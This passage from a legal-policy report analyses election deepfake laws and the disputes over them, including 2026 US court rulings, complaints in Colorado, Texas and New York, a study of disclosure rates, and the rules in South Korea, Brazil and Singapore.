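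In defamation, recklessness means disregarding the risk that a statement is false, which honest speakers do not do. Under Act 191, it meant disregarding the risk that a candidate would lose votes, which did not separate honest critics from dishonest ones. Dawn O'Brien told the court that she intended her images to persuade people to vote against the governor, or did not care if they did.

Recklessness usually covers only unjustifiable risks, so Hawaii could have argued that fair criticism is justified. But then an official or a jury would have to decide when it is justifiable to take votes away from a governor. Park worried that under such judgments, speakers would have to act on their own guesses about risk and officials would enforce the law according to their own biases.

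Requiring knowledge that the image was fake would not have protected O'Brien or the Babylon Bee, since both know their images are fake. Requiring intent to deceive would have helped them more, because satirists generally want the audience to get the joke.

Act 191 was also very broad. At the hearing the state's lawyer conceded that it covered a private message that only one person saw. It applied to anything made with "digital technology" but did not define the term, so it might have covered a cropped photograph.

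Hawaii also failed to show that less restrictive alternatives were inadequate. Its own expert agreed that people with stronger media literacy are more likely to recognise political deepfakes, and objected mainly that teaching media literacy would cost more than a ban. Park replied that a state may not sacrifice speech for efficiency. Hawaii's lawyers had also conceded that much of what Act 191 restricted was already unprotected defamation, which made it unclear why the state needed a new law. Park also found no sign that legislators had considered a milder law before passing this one. Other states can easily avoid that last mistake by holding hearings on the alternatives and recording why they rejected them.

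### The narrower laws these judges suggested

Mendez thought California could have limited AB 2839 to false speech that actually interferes with voting or that coerces or intimidates voters, or to checkable falsehoods about when, where and how to vote. It could also have let only candidates who had really suffered harm sue, as in defamation law. Park also mentioned limiting suits to harmed candidates, and noted that the plaintiffs had pointed to an existing Hawaii law against knowingly publishing false information about voting times and places or about a candidate's withdrawal.

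A law against misleading people about voting procedure is probably the safest of these. In a 2018 case about clothing at polling stations, the Supreme Court said in passing that it did not doubt a state's power to prohibit messages "intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures". Such a law would probably cover a call telling people that voting in a primary uses up their vote for November. It would not cover a fake about two fire stations, because that lie is about a candidate.

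Allowing only injured candidates to sue solves the problem of partisan plaintiffs, but candidates would again have to prove that they lost votes. Damage to reputation would be easier to prove, but a law limited to that harm would add little to defamation law except where the words are true or harmless and only the recording is fake.

### Three complaints in Montana

Accountability in State Government, an independent political committee in Montana, sent out flyers with photographs of candidates that it had altered with AI to add pride flags and preferred pronouns. Three of the candidates complained to Chris Gallus, the state's commissioner of political practices, who wrote to the committee that he was investigating. In May 2026 the committee and its treasurer, former legislator Dan Bartel, sued, according to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*.

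Montana's 2025 law is milder than California's in that a campaign can use AI content if it adds a disclaimer, and the duty applies only in the 60 days before an election. But it is stricter in that the state does not have to show that harm is likely. The state only has to show that the ad depicts a candidate or party with the intent to injure their reputation "or otherwise deceive a voter", as quoted in MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). Read literally, the "or" means that intent to injure a reputation is enough, so a campaign could break the law without intending to deceive anyone. Most attack ads are meant to injure a reputation.

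On 16 September Judge Susan Watters temporarily barred Montana from enforcing the law against the committee and Bartel. She found that protecting elections was a compelling interest, but that the law discriminated by content and viewpoint and was too broad to survive strict scrutiny. Gallus had told the court that he would dismiss the candidates' complaints, but she ruled that this did not end the case. Her order allowed the committee to run the ads it had planned for that autumn's legislative races (Lutey, 2026, *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*).

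The ruling is preliminary, so it decides only that the plaintiffs will probably win. It also protects only them. Watters cited Trump v. CASA (2025), in which the Supreme Court limited federal judges' power to issue orders that benefit people outside the case. Another Montana campaign that wants to run an unlabelled fake would have to sue for itself or wait for a complaint and raise the same defence.

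Still, the order should worry states that rely on labels. California had banned most unlabelled fakes and let any recipient sue, while Montana's law let campaigns publish whatever they liked with a disclaimer. Montana's law failed in court anyway, most likely because it required the label only on hostile ads.

### The challenges to Minnesota's law

Kohls also sued over Minnesota's law in September 2024, together with Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator. Judge Laura Provinzino refused to suspend the law. She found that it did not cover Kohls's videos because he labelled them as parody, so he could not challenge it, and that Franson had waited too long to ask for a suspension. The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and six other states, upheld the refusal in February 2026.

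This decision gives supporters of Minnesota's deepfake law little reassurance, because the judge's reasons concerned who was suing and when, not whether the law is constitutional. In 2014, the Eighth Circuit struck down Minnesota's earlier law on false statements about ballot questions. The deepfake law is narrower because it covers only realistic fakes of real people. But like the earlier law, it requires proof of knowledge or reckless disregard, not proof of harm.

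Kohls could not sue in Minnesota because his Harris video was labeled a parody. The same label did not prevent him from suing in California, where the state had admitted that a voter might take the video as real. Judge Park likewise let the Babylon Bee sue because readers had mistaken its jokes for news.

X Corp., which owns the platform X, also sued over the Minnesota law in 2025. Provinzino paused its constitutional claims during Kohls and Franson's appeal but let it argue in the meantime that Section 230 overrides the law, according to internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025). In December 2025 she ruled against X on the Section 230 claim because X had not shown that the law was likely to harm it, as reported in Law360's *X Corp. v. Ellison*. She did not decide whether Section 230 overrides the law. FindLaw reports that she found harm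 unlikely partly because X was unlikely to act with the reckless disregard that the law requires. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* notes that she did not address the free speech claim.

A strict mental-state requirement can protect speakers, but it can also make a statute harder to challenge. A platform that would almost never have the required knowledge has trouble showing that the law threatens it.

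### The appeal in the Ninth Circuit

California did not appeal the ruling on AB 2839. The appeal now before the Ninth Circuit, No. 25-6138, concerns only AB 2655, and the main issue is whether Section 230 overrides it. The state filed its opening brief in January 2026 and its opponents answered in March. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's history of the case ends with those briefs and lists no decision.

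The judges could still rule on free speech, because Bursch and colleagues ask them to strike down AB 2655 on that ground even if they reject the Section 230 argument. California conceded in the lower court that strict scrutiny applies to the law. A ruling for California on Section 230 would probably not settle the free speech question, because the state's promise not to enforce the law against platforms would lapse and the satirists could revive their own constitutional claims.

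### The states' best arguments

California argued that AB 2839 applied only to content that falsely appears to be an authentic record of real events. Anyone could still say that Harris was incompetent or invent a speech for her in print. The law prohibited something closer to forging a document than to expressing a false opinion.

Warnings removed only part of a fake confession's influence in Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments, so fact-checking may be a weaker substitute for regulation than Mendez assumed. But Christopher Lucas, one of the satirists' experts and a co-author of the survey that found fake video no more deceptive than text, told the courts that media literacy works better than a ban.

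The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) filed a brief supporting California that compared AB 2839 to laws against impersonating officials and using a person's likeness without permission. This comparison is better than the one with fraud because the harm is the taking of someone's voice, so a court need not guess how anybody voted. But EPIC conceded that "AB 2839 sweeps more broadly" than those laws. A statute closer to them would probably have to allow parody and commentary, the most important uses of a politician's image in a campaign.

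The state also compared its disclaimers to the rules requiring political advertisers to name their sponsors, which courts review less strictly than other compelled speech. Mendez replied that satirists are not campaign advertisers, and that under Ninth Circuit precedent even a pure transparency rule for non-commercial speech faces strict scrutiny. His reply is stronger for comedians than for campaigns that buy television time, since those campaigns already have to say who paid.

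Cohn (2026), in *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom*, argues against the states on behalf of two groups that oppose restrictions on online speech. Cohn points out that people once had similar fears about the printing press and the telegraph. This shows that such fears recur, but not that they are always wrong. Cohn's better point is that AB 2655 restricts even true speech about candidates, such as their real words in a cloned voice.

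California argued as a fallback that judges should uphold a law if its valid uses outnumber its invalid ones. Mendez rejected this because a law that discriminates by viewpoint does so every time the state applies it. Protect Democracy, a group that campaigns against threats to elections, had asked him early in the case not to cut short the development of constitutional deepfake rules, according to Tech Policy Press. He partly met this request by listing narrower laws.

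### Which combinations survive

To punish a political falsehood for its content, a state must generally prove fault and identify a specific harm that the law already recognises, such as a damaged reputation, a loss by fraud or interference with voting. It needs both, however strong its case on either one. For speech about candidates, fault means at least recklessness about whether the statement is true.

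| Rule | Mental state | Harm | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defamation of a candidate | Knowledge or recklessness about falsity | Damage to reputation | Upheld by the Supreme Court |
| Defamation of a private person | Negligence | Actual injury | Upheld by the Supreme Court |
| Recorded calls without consent | None | None, and the message is irrelevant | Left in force by the Supreme Court |
| Possessing obscene books for sale | None | None | Struck down by the Supreme Court |
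| Lying about a medal | Knowledge | None | Struck down by the Supreme Court |
| California's AB 2839 | Knowledge or recklessness about falsity | Reasonably likely | Struck down by a trial judge |
| Hawaii's Act 191 | Recklessness, including about harm | Only a risk | Struck down by a trial judge |
| Montana's label rule | Intent to injure or deceive | None | Probably unconstitutional, on a preliminary ruling |
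| Minnesota's ban | Knowledge or recklessness, plus intent to influence | None | Undecided |
| Fakes about how to vote | Intent to mislead | Interference with voting | Encouraged by judges but untested |
| Suits by candidates over fakes that harmed them | Knowledge or recklessness | Proven | Suggested by judges but untested |
| A label on every realistic fake in a paid ad | Negligence or none | None | Untested |

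Unlike the Supreme Court's decisions, the three trial rulings don't bind other courts. All three came from states in the Ninth Circuit, which has demanding precedents on compelled speech. A judge in Michigan or Texas could read Alvarez differently. Michigan's law at least requires both an intent to change votes by deception and a likelihood of doing so, but it uses the same "reasonably likely" wording that Mendez found too vague.

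The last row matters to the most states, because 28 have disclosure rules. Such a rule would avoid the main faults that Mendez found in California's if it covered flattering and hostile fakes alike, applied only to paid advertising and required a label of reasonable size. He criticised California for singling out satire instead of requiring labels on deceptive media generally, but he also held that compelled labels face strict scrutiny, and he was not ruling on a general label law. A rule like this might also be valid without proof of intent if the penalty were a modest fine or an order to add the label, since Smith and Counterman both overturned criminal convictions and Gertz concerned damages.

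## State deepfake laws in the 2026 American campaign

While judges decided whether California, Hawaii and Montana could keep their deepfake laws, candidates elsewhere tried to use the laws still in force. Hawaii's law played no part in the campaign because a federal court struck it down in January, and its restrictions applied only from February to November of election years (The Washington Times, 2026). Most of the other disputes were about whether a fake was a joke or when it appeared.

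### Senator Kipp's complaint in Colorado

Cathy Kipp, a Democratic state senator from Fort Collins, sponsored the bill that put Proposition NN on Colorado's November ballot. The measure lets the state keep tax revenue it would otherwise have to refund and spend it on schools. In June the Independence Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposed the measure, released a 45-second AI video showing Kipp as a grocery cashier. In the video, she refuses to give a customer his change and says harshly that management is keeping it to fund education.

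Kipp complained to the secretary of state's office on 5 August, as Wilson (2026) reported in *State Senator Tests Colorado’s ‘Deepfake Disclosure’ Law*. That was exactly 90 days before the election, and Colorado's rule covers fakes of candidates only in the 90 days before a general election. The video was older than that, but it was still online, and Kipp was running for re-election. A spokesperson for the office said hers was the first complaint made within the 90-day period.

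The state prescribes the label almost word for word. The label must tell viewers that the content "depicts speech or conduct that falsely appears to be authentic or truthful", in text about as large as any other text on screen, and the file's metadata must identify the AI tool. The Institute's label read "AI generated content because who gets a human cashier these days?" and appeared in small type for about three seconds.

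Anyone who believes that a person has broken Colorado's deepfake law may file a complaint under the section of the Colorado Statutes headed *Enforcement*. In some circumstances, a rule in the Code of Colorado Regulations, *Complaints filed under section 1-45-111.7, C.R.S*, presumes that the fake was made with generative AI unless the accused shows otherwise. Kipp didn't need that presumption because the Institute had itself labeled the fake as AI-generated.

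The state's Elections Division took up her complaint in September and argued that the Institute broke the label rule. The hearing officer, Macon Cowles, agreed that the label was defective but dismissed the complaint because the law excludes satire and parody, according to Focal News' *Colorado Hearing Officer Tosses Deepfake Complaint Against Independence Institute* (2026). Kipp cannot refile it. The dismissal may not be final. In a 2024 campaign finance case, the Colorado Secretary of State's *Procedural Order Regarding AHO's Initial Decision* (2024) explained that the deputy secretary may review a hearing officer's decision and is not bound by it. Two other deepfake complaints were awaiting review in late November.

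### Whether satire depends on the maker or the viewer

Colorado's statute does not define satire or parody, so each side supplied a definition. The Elections Division focused on the maker's intent, arguing that the video's purpose was express political advocacy and that it did not parody anything identifiable that Kipp had said or done. David Lane, the Institute's lawyer, instead considered the audience and argued that no reasonable person would take the video's events as real.

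The two definitions give the same result for most jokes and most lies, but not all. A test of the maker's purpose protects a comedian whose deadpan fake fools half her audience, but a test of the viewer's belief does not. The belief test protects a campaign that tries to deceive people with a fake too clumsy to fool anyone, while the purpose test does not.

The Division's argument about purpose is weak because the same work can be both satire and advocacy. Most political satirists want their audience to think less of someone, and Dawn O'Brien told the Hawaii court that she hoped her images would lose the governor votes. If wanting to influence voters disqualified a joke, the exemption would protect only satirists with no preference about who won. The point about identifiable statements is better, since a parody has to imitate something. But a cashier who keeps the change for education is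 a recognisable, exaggerated version of the measure that Kipp sponsored.

Lane's test has a different problem, because many deepfake laws already apply only to fakes that a reasonable viewer would take as real. An exemption only for clips that fool nobody would therefore add nothing. To have any effect, the exemption must protect some jokes that some reasonable people believe, which means the law must consider the maker's purpose.

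However, it is easy to claim a purpose afterwards. Courts have dealt with this problem in contract law, where a Virginia man who said he had sold his farm as a joke lost because his words and conduct had conveyed a real sale. A hearing officer could treat satire the same way and ask whether the clip and its setting showed that the maker was joking, whatever he now says. Under that test, the Institute's bad label probably helped it a little, because a forger would not write a joke about human cashiers, but it would have helped more if viewers had been able to read it.

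A test of purpose also works badly when an AI agent produces satire that no person intended. If the agent finds that absurd scenes do well with test viewers, it will post them, and the campaign would then have to argue that the agent meant them as satire. A test based on what the clip conveys avoids this problem.

Three complaints in Montana about flyers that added pride flags and pronouns to candidates' photographs also ended because the flyers were treated as satire. In *Declaration of Commissioner Christopher J. Gallus*, Gallus (2026) told the federal court that he had given the committee behind the flyers more time to respond because the deepfake law was new and a lawsuit was pending. He asked for an official response on 30 July, and on 10 August the committee's lawyer urged him to dismiss the complaints. On 20 August he told the court that he would. He did so because he considered the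 flyers satire, according to *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client’s AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* (2026), a press release from the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents the committee.

That conclusion is harder to defend on Lane's test than the Colorado one. Voters do not expect a state senator to work a till, but many candidates put pronouns on their flyers. If readers took the photographs as genuine, only the committee's purpose could make them satire. The commissioner's concession is weak evidence of how he would treat the next flyer, because he was defending the law in court at the time and dismissing the complaints might have ended the lawsuit. The judge still barred enforcement against the committee, as Lutey reported.

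A federal judge in Vermont blocked the state's investigation of a person who had made a satirical AI video about a member of Congress, according to *Democrat AG Targeted a Content Creator for Bashing Leftist Candidate* (Charles, 2026), an article for the conservative site Townhall.

### Timing and parody in Texas

Vikki Goodwin filed her criminal complaint against Dan Patrick with the Travis County Sheriff's Office on 19 September. The Texas ban covers videos published within 30 days of an election, which in 2026 meant from 4 October, 15 days after she filed. Walker reported that Goodwin argued the 30 days should be counted back from the start of early voting on 19 October, which would make the period begin on the day she filed.

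Texas judges would probably hesitate to read a criminal law as broadly as she does. The Texas text refers to an election, whereas Minnesota's legislators wrote absentee voting into their law because they wanted to cover it. Her reading does have a sensible purpose, because a fake can mislead early voters just as easily as election-day voters.

Patrick's campaign took the videos down the next day, according to Goodwin's communications director, Sophia Mirto, who told Leggio that the removal "seems like an admission of guilt." It is poor evidence of guilt, because a campaign trying to obey the law would also have removed the videos before October. If they had stayed up into October, a prosecutor could have argued that the campaign was still distributing them, much as Colorado officials pursued a June video that was still online in August.

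The complaint had two problems besides timing. Goodwin swore that Patrick aimed to "deceive Texans, injure a candidate, or influence" the outcome, but a prosecutor must prove both an intent to deceive when the video was made and an intent to injure a candidate or influence the outcome. Her affidavit also accused Patrick of posting the video, whereas the offence requires that the same person also created it. The sheriff could still investigate, but a prosecutor would have to fill both gaps.

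Allen Blakemore, Patrick's spokesman, called the material a parody "produced to entertain" and said that no reasonable person could see it any other way. The first claim, about intent, matters more in Texas, because a campaign that meant only to entertain did not intend to deceive. The second, about effect, is useful as evidence of intent, since a jury will doubt that a campaign hoped to fool people with a video nobody could believe. A shirt reading "taxes" at a football game supports both claims. Walker's survey of legal threats over AI ads, published on 2 October, mentions the complaint but no charge.

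Other candidates sent warning letters. Jessica Bichler, a Democrat running for the North Carolina Senate, sent one in August to her opponent, Michael Lee. North Carolina has no law against AI in campaign ads. At the end of September, Rebecca Cooke's lawyers sent one to Derrick Van Orden in Wisconsin, objecting to a "pattern" of videos that attributed false statements to her. He replied with an AI video of a duck in a Democratic Socialists of America T-shirt yelling "cease and desist". Such a letter compels nobody, but it can matter later, because once Van Orden had received it, he could no longer easily claim not to know that Cooke disowned the statements.

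### A forgery charge in New York

The clearest use of an intent-based rule came from outside deepfake law. Jonathan Rinaldi ran as a Republican for a New York City Council seat in Queens in 2025 and lost. In June 2026 prosecutors charged him with third-degree forgery and possession of forged instruments (ABC News, *New York City Council candidate is accused of forgery over AI-generated posts*, 2026). He could face up to two years in prison.

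Prosecutors allege that Rinaldi posted an endorsement sheet carrying the real logo of the Queens Jewish Alliance, which had not endorsed him. They also say he invented a *New York Post* story in which Robert Holden, a Democratic council member, backed him, with a doctored photograph of the two shaking hands. Other posts used AI videos to show endorsements from a police precinct and an elementary school. Rinaldi told the Associated Press that the arrest was an attack on free speech, and he would neither confirm nor deny that he had made the posts.

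In New York, a person commits third-degree forgery by falsely making or altering a "written instrument" with intent to defraud, deceive or injure someone. Prosecutors do not have to show that any voter believed the endorsement, but they must prove intent, and some of the evidence apparently comes from the AI tool. According to the charges, Rinaldi's instructions for the handshake picture included "face swap the man on the left" and "they are both bald just change the face". Someone who types that is asking for a specific false image. The prompts are better evidence of intent than his alleged remark, in a recorded call with the head of the Alliance, that he had to use "every available tool". That remark came after the post appeared, and it could describe an aggressive campaign as easily as a dishonest one.

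New York's deepfake law, adopted in 2024, requires disclosure in campaign materials and lets a targeted candidate ask a court to block a fake. The election was long over by the time of the arrest, so a court order would have achieved little. Several of the alleged fakes also used the names of other people and institutions to flatter Rinaldi, so they did not attack a rival who could sue. Forgery law covers them whatever software he used, which supports Gardner and Cleland's argument for punishing deception regardless of the technology.

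The older crime, forgery, has limits too. Its definition of a written instrument covers written or printed matter, including online writing. An endorsement sheet and a fake news story fit that easily, but a video of a candidate speaking in a cloned voice does not obviously fit. It would also not cover a manager who let an agent post whatever performed best, because he ordered no particular fake. Prosecutors have a stronger free speech position than Hawaii had, since a forged endorsement misuses a real organisation's name, just as impersonating an official misuses the government's. Rinaldi could still point out that the law covers an intent to "deceive" without requiring any harm, the kind of offence that troubled the justices in the military medals case.

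### Labels in Michigan

Michigan's law had led to only one campaign finance complaint over an AI-generated ad by 13 July 2026, about two years after it passed, according to Hermani (2026) in *AI campaign ads are here. Is Michigan’s new deepfake law ready?* Some candidates were labelling their ads enthusiastically. In June, Aric Nesbitt, then a Republican candidate for governor, posted an AI ad in which he drives a tractor towards the Democratic governor, Gretchen Whitmer, who has fallen over. At the end, an AI version of Dana Nessel, the Democratic attorney general, tells viewers that Michigan law requires her to disclose that AI made the whole video.

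Nesbitt therefore used one deepfake to label another. A spoken notice at the end would not be enough by itself in Michigan, which requires written text on screen throughout a video. The ad shows that a labeling rule does little to restrain a campaign willing to comply. The rule did not make the tractor scene any milder, and the scene shocked some viewers.

It is unclear why there was only one complaint. Campaigns may be labelling their fakes, or people may see little point in complaining under a law that requires proof of knowledge, intent to deceive and a likely effect on votes. Hermani was also writing in July, before most voters had paid attention to the November race. The law's sponsor, Penelope Tsernoglou, was already arguing that the technology was moving very fast and that voters needed protection from its misuse.

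### How often campaigns disclose AI content

Gueorguieva and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on disclosure in a November 2026 study of about 8,200 campaign websites, 4,200 X accounts and 2,076 emails. They ran the text through Pangram, a commercial AI detector, and used GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model, to classify the images. The tools flagged 7.6% of 29,996 text samples and 6.1% of 104,562 images, nearly all of which came from X.

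They then searched the website text for labels and found one disclosure, a statement that the site contained AI-made content, which did not identify which content was AI-made. Two of the researchers also checked 505 randomly chosen X posts with flagged images and found no disclosure from either the candidates or the platform.

None of the 505 posts carried a label, but some of their images were probably not AI-made. The researchers had tested the image detector on 340 pictures, half of which an earlier study had classed as AI. It agreed with that study's classifications 78.3% of the time, with 16.5% false negatives and 5.2% false positives. These figures add up to 100%, so they must be shares of all 340 pictures. The detector had therefore wrongly flagged about 18 of the 170 real ones, or roughly one in ten. At that rate, it would have flagged about 10% of the campaign images even if no campaign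 had used AI, but it flagged only 6.1%. Its false-positive rate must have been lower on the campaign images, but it is unknown how many of the 505 posts contained ordinary photographs, which need no label.

Even an image that really is AI-generated may not need a label. Nearly all the labelling laws cover only deceptive content, and the researchers did not try to judge which images were deceptive. Most of the laws apply for between 30 and 120 days before an election, while the X posts ran from five months before the election to one month after. The study also left out video, the format that Kipp, Goodwin and Cooke complained about. It shows that campaigns rarely volunteer that they have used AI, and Gueorguieva and colleagues offer it only as an early sign of possible non-compliance. It cannot show how often campaigns break the labelling rules, and neither can the Wesleyan Media Project's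 figure for unlabelled AI ads.

The study also compared candidates before and after their own state's law took effect, and with candidates elsewhere in the same year. Overall, the laws made no detectable difference to how much AI content campaigns produced. Candidates for federal office used slightly less when a law applied, but those for state and city office did not, and the researchers warn that the laws may not have caused even the federal difference. These results are weak evidence about deception, because a law against misleading fakes gives a campaign no reason to stop using AI to draft its web page.

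Campaign spending records cannot replace labels on AI content. Of 129 candidates who had reported paying for AI tools, the detectors found no AI content from about half, and only four had bought tools that make images or other media. Campaigns that hire designers may not even know that the designers use AI. A bill that Representative Shontel Brown introduced in October 2026 would require a standard notice or symbol on simulated or altered video and audio of federal candidates and others, instead of leaving each state to define deception.

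### What decided each dispute

| Dispute | Rule | Deciding element | Last reported position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kipp, Colorado | Label required | Satire | Dismissed, though the label was defective |
| Three candidates, Montana | Label required | Satire, then free speech | Commissioner promised to dismiss; judge barred enforcement against the committee |
| Goodwin, Texas | Ban requiring intent to deceive | Probably timing | Complaint filed; videos removed |
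| Rinaldi, New York | Forgery | Intent | Charged in June |
| Babylon Bee and O'Brien, Hawaii | Ban requiring recklessness | Free speech | Law struck down |

Officials in the Colorado and Montana disputes did not have to decide whether the makers knew their images were fake, because nobody doubted it. The mental elements that legislators argued over, such as knowledge and recklessness, are most useful for distinguishing a forger from someone the forger has fooled. The 2026 complaints were mostly about open mockery, brought against people who had made or commissioned it. Candidates quickly notice a video that shows them as a mean cashier, but they may never see a plausible clip that misquotes them on a local issue, and if they do, they may be unable to prove who made it.

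Enforcement was also slow. Colorado investigators took up Kipp's complaint within weeks, but news of the decision came on 25 November, 16 weeks after she filed and three weeks after voters approved Proposition NN. If she had won, the Institute might have paid a penalty, but the proper label would have come too late to inform voters.

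## Rules abroad that ask little or nothing about intent

South Korea's law on election deepfakes depends mainly on how realistic a clip is and when it appears. That allowed election officials to work quickly during the 2025 presidential campaign, when they requested the deletion of 10,510 deepfakes. Colorado officials, by comparison, needed 16 weeks to decide one complaint about one video. Brazil, Singapore, the European Union and Britain also rely less on intent than most American states do, though nearly all of their rules still include some mental element.

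### South Korea's ninety-day ban

Article 82-8 of South Korea's Public Official Election Act covers AI-generated sounds, images and videos that are hard to tell from reality. From 90 days before a vote until election day, nobody may make, edit, distribute, show or post them for campaigning. The ban took effect on 29 January 2024. Offenders face up to seven years in prison or a fine of 10 million to 50 million won (roughly $7,000 to $35,000).

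South Korea bans campaign deepfakes in the 90 days before an election, including labelled and flattering ones. Before that period, campaigns may use deepfakes if they label them. Prosecutors must show a campaigning purpose, but not that the clip was false, that it harmed anyone or that its maker meant to deceive. The purpose requirement excludes about as few people as the American clauses on intent to influence an election. Korea's general criminal code excuses people who did not know the facts that make their act a crime, so a volunteer who thought a clip was genuine should escape conviction, though officials can still have the clip deleted.

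In the first 19 days of the ban, South Korea's National Election Commission found 129 deepfakes that it considered illegal, according to The Korea Herald's *Election watchdog busts political deepfakes ahead of South Korea's April general election* (2024). Korea JoongAng Daily's *Authorities vow 'strict punishment' for the creation, spread of AI deepfake videos* reports that the commission had requested 388 deletions by the end of the April 2024 campaign, compared with 10,510 the following year. Asia Business Daily's *Eradicating Deepfake in Presidential Election* gives the 2024 total as 387. In 2026, the commission had made 8,832 requests before the local elections of 3 June.

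The 27-fold rise between 2024 and 2025 does not measure the increase in deception, because tools had improved, a presidential race attracts more attention than hundreds of district races, and the commission had assigned many more staff to the search. The figures count removal requests, so some of the posts may have stayed up.

Punishments are far rarer. The news report *Deepfakes, real votes* compares the 8,832 requests in 2026 with 32 warnings, one request for an investigation and two criminal complaints, or about one formal step against a person for every 250 requests. Yang (2026) reported that the commission had recorded 1,482 violations of election law of all kinds by 31 May, 270 of which had led to criminal complaints. The two sets of figures are not quite comparable, because an ordinary violation usually has a known suspect.

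The commission filed one of its two complaints on 9 February, against a candidate named Park, for spreading false information with a deepfake. He withdrew two weeks later. *Deepfakes, real votes* describes the complaint as the first report to the police since the deepfake provisions became law. If so, the commission had reported nobody over the deepfakes of 2024 and 2025. The 90-day ban did not begin until 5 March, so Park was accused of spreading falsehoods, which is closer to an American charge than to a breach of the ban.

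OECD's *AI Deepfake Videos Used for Election Misinformation* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that police have also investigated whether a campaign for governor of Gyeongnam province made deepfakes to defame an opponent, and that public officials are suspected of taking part. A deletion request would do little to settle such an allegation, because the question is who ordered the videos.

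### Brazil's electoral court

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) runs national elections, judges disputes about them and writes many of the detailed rules. Under the TSE's *Resolução nº 23.732* (2024), anyone responsible for electoral advertising that contains AI-generated material must state prominently that the material is fabricated or manipulated and which technology they used. The duty does not cover routine touch-ups, logos or the customary composite photograph of a candidate beside a supporter.

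A separate article bans deepfakes outright. Nobody may use synthetic audio or video that creates, replaces or alters the image or voice of a person, whether living, dead or fictional, to harm or favour a candidacy, even with the person's consent. The resolution treats a breach as an abuse of political power and a misuse of the media, for which a candidate can lose their registration to run or, if elected, their office. Platforms that do not immediately remove unlabelled synthetic content during the election period share civil and administrative liability for it.

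In March 2026 the TSE added more rules in its *Resolução nº 23.755*. In the 72 hours before the vote and the 24 hours after it, nobody may publish new synthetic content showing a candidate or public figure, even with a label. Companies that offer AI systems may not recommend or rank candidates, even if a user asks them to. A judge may also shift the burden of proof to the accused when the complainant would find it too hard to show that a clip is fake. The accused must then explain how and at which stages they used AI, and prove that the information is true. A vendor with no log of where its agent's quotations came from would find this very difficult.

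Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) needed to know little about the speaker or the audience to uphold a fine in *Regimental Appeal in Electoral Special Appeal No. 0600201-63.2024.6.06.0118* (2026). Evandro Leitão, who won the 2024 race for mayor of Fortaleza, had posted a TikTok video in which altered versions of Barack Obama, Taylor Swift, Tom Cruise and Cristiano Ronaldo backed him. He argued that the editing was crude and obviously humorous, and a regional court had agreed that the clip could neither help nor harm a candidacy. In May 2026 the TSE unanimously upheld the fine of R$15,000 (about $2,900), because the ban is "objective" and applies "regardless of proof of potential to mislead the voter".

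On that reading the ban punishes the use of a forbidden technique, whatever the user meant and whatever viewers believed, so it is not really effect-based either. The advantage is that a campaign can tell in advance whether it is using a clone of Taylor Swift. The drawback is that an obvious joke is as illegal as a forged confession. The fine also came about 18 months after the election, and Leitão kept his office.

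The court changed course within four months. In July 2026 the Liberal Party had shown its convention an AI-generated video of former president Jair Bolsonaro, who is in prison for leading a coup attempt. In the video he endorsed his son Flávio, the party's candidate against President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. In *Brazil's Top Electoral Court Weighs a Bolsonaro Deepfake*, Santos (2026) identified the issue as whether such a video is illegal even if it deceives nobody.

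On 1 September, Brazil's electoral court held that content counts as a deepfake only if it is realistic enough to pass for a real recording, according to *TSE define condições para conteúdo de IA ser considerado deepfake* (Meio News, 2026). The judges also held, by five votes to two, that the ban covers only electoral advertising. By four votes to three, they refused to act against the video. The majority regarded it as part of a private event, not an ad for the public, according to *Brazil's electoral court sets new standards for AI deepfakes* (Savarese, 2026).

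Three of the four judges in that majority had joined the unanimous ruling against Leitão. Under the new test he would have had a much better defence, since he had argued all along that nobody could take his clip as real. Jornal de Brasília expected the decision to affect more than 50 pending cases (*TSE julga proibição de deepfakes e pode impactar mais de 50 ações*, 2026). The new definition's appearance test is sensible, but the court introduced it about a month before the first round of voting, when campaigns had already planned their ads around the old definition.

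Lawyers had warned that the rules were unstable. Coura, Liz and Gomes, in *Deepfake e Inteligência Artificial generativa*, argue that the rules treat similar content differently, because a generator can now create from scratch what once required altering a real video. The same clip might only need a "synthetic content" label, or it might be banned as a deepfake. ARTIGO 19 (2026), a free expression group, credited the court with accepting public suggestions on the 2026 changes but found ambiguities and gaps in the text.

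During the campaign, the fact-checking agency Lupa counted more than 900 AI-edited items that went viral in two months, mostly aimed at the two leading candidates (Caniato, *A enxurrada de deepfakes de Lula e Flávio Bolsonaro no primeiro turno*, 2026). By mid-September the court had taken down more than 40 items, including ordinary falsehoods that involved no AI (Sputnik Brasil, *Mídia*, 2026). These counts suggest that judges acted on only a small share of what circulated, though many of the 900 items may have been legal.

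Individual orders were fast. On 13 October a judge gave Flávio Bolsonaro and a congressman, Nikolas Ferreira, 24 hours to remove a video attacking Lula (Brasil de Fato, *TSE ordena que Flávio e Nikolas removam vídeo de crianças contra Lula*, 2026). Eight days later the court's president, Kassio Nunes Marques, suspended posts after Lula's campaign complained about artificial content on 32 profiles (Agência Brasil, *Nunes Marques suspende postagens ilegais contra campanha de Lula*, 2026).

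Heavier sanctions take longer. By 21 October the court had registered 804 technology-related cases about the presidential race, compared with 325 in 2022, according to Meio News' *TSE bate recorde com 804 ações na reta final do 2º turno* (2026). Most sought quick remedies such as content removal. Twelve were investigations into abuse of power, which can lead to a winner losing office. Lawyers for the campaigns expected judgments in those cases close to the 2030 election, so a winner could serve most of a term before being removed.

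Criminal liability in Brazil still depends on knowledge, because the deepfake article refers to a provision of the Electoral Code that punishes spreading claims the speaker knows to be untrue. A campaign can therefore be fined without proof that anyone lied, but a prison sentence should require that proof.

### Singapore's realistic fakes

Singapore's parliament passed a narrower ban in October 2024, and it came into force in January 2025, as Xinhua's *Singapore enforces law to tackle fake online election ads* (2025) reported. The Parliament of Singapore's *Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Bill* (2024) makes it an offence to publish online election advertising during the election period if it is made at least partly by digital means, shows a candidate saying or doing something they did not, and is realistic enough that some members of the public would reasonably believe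 it.

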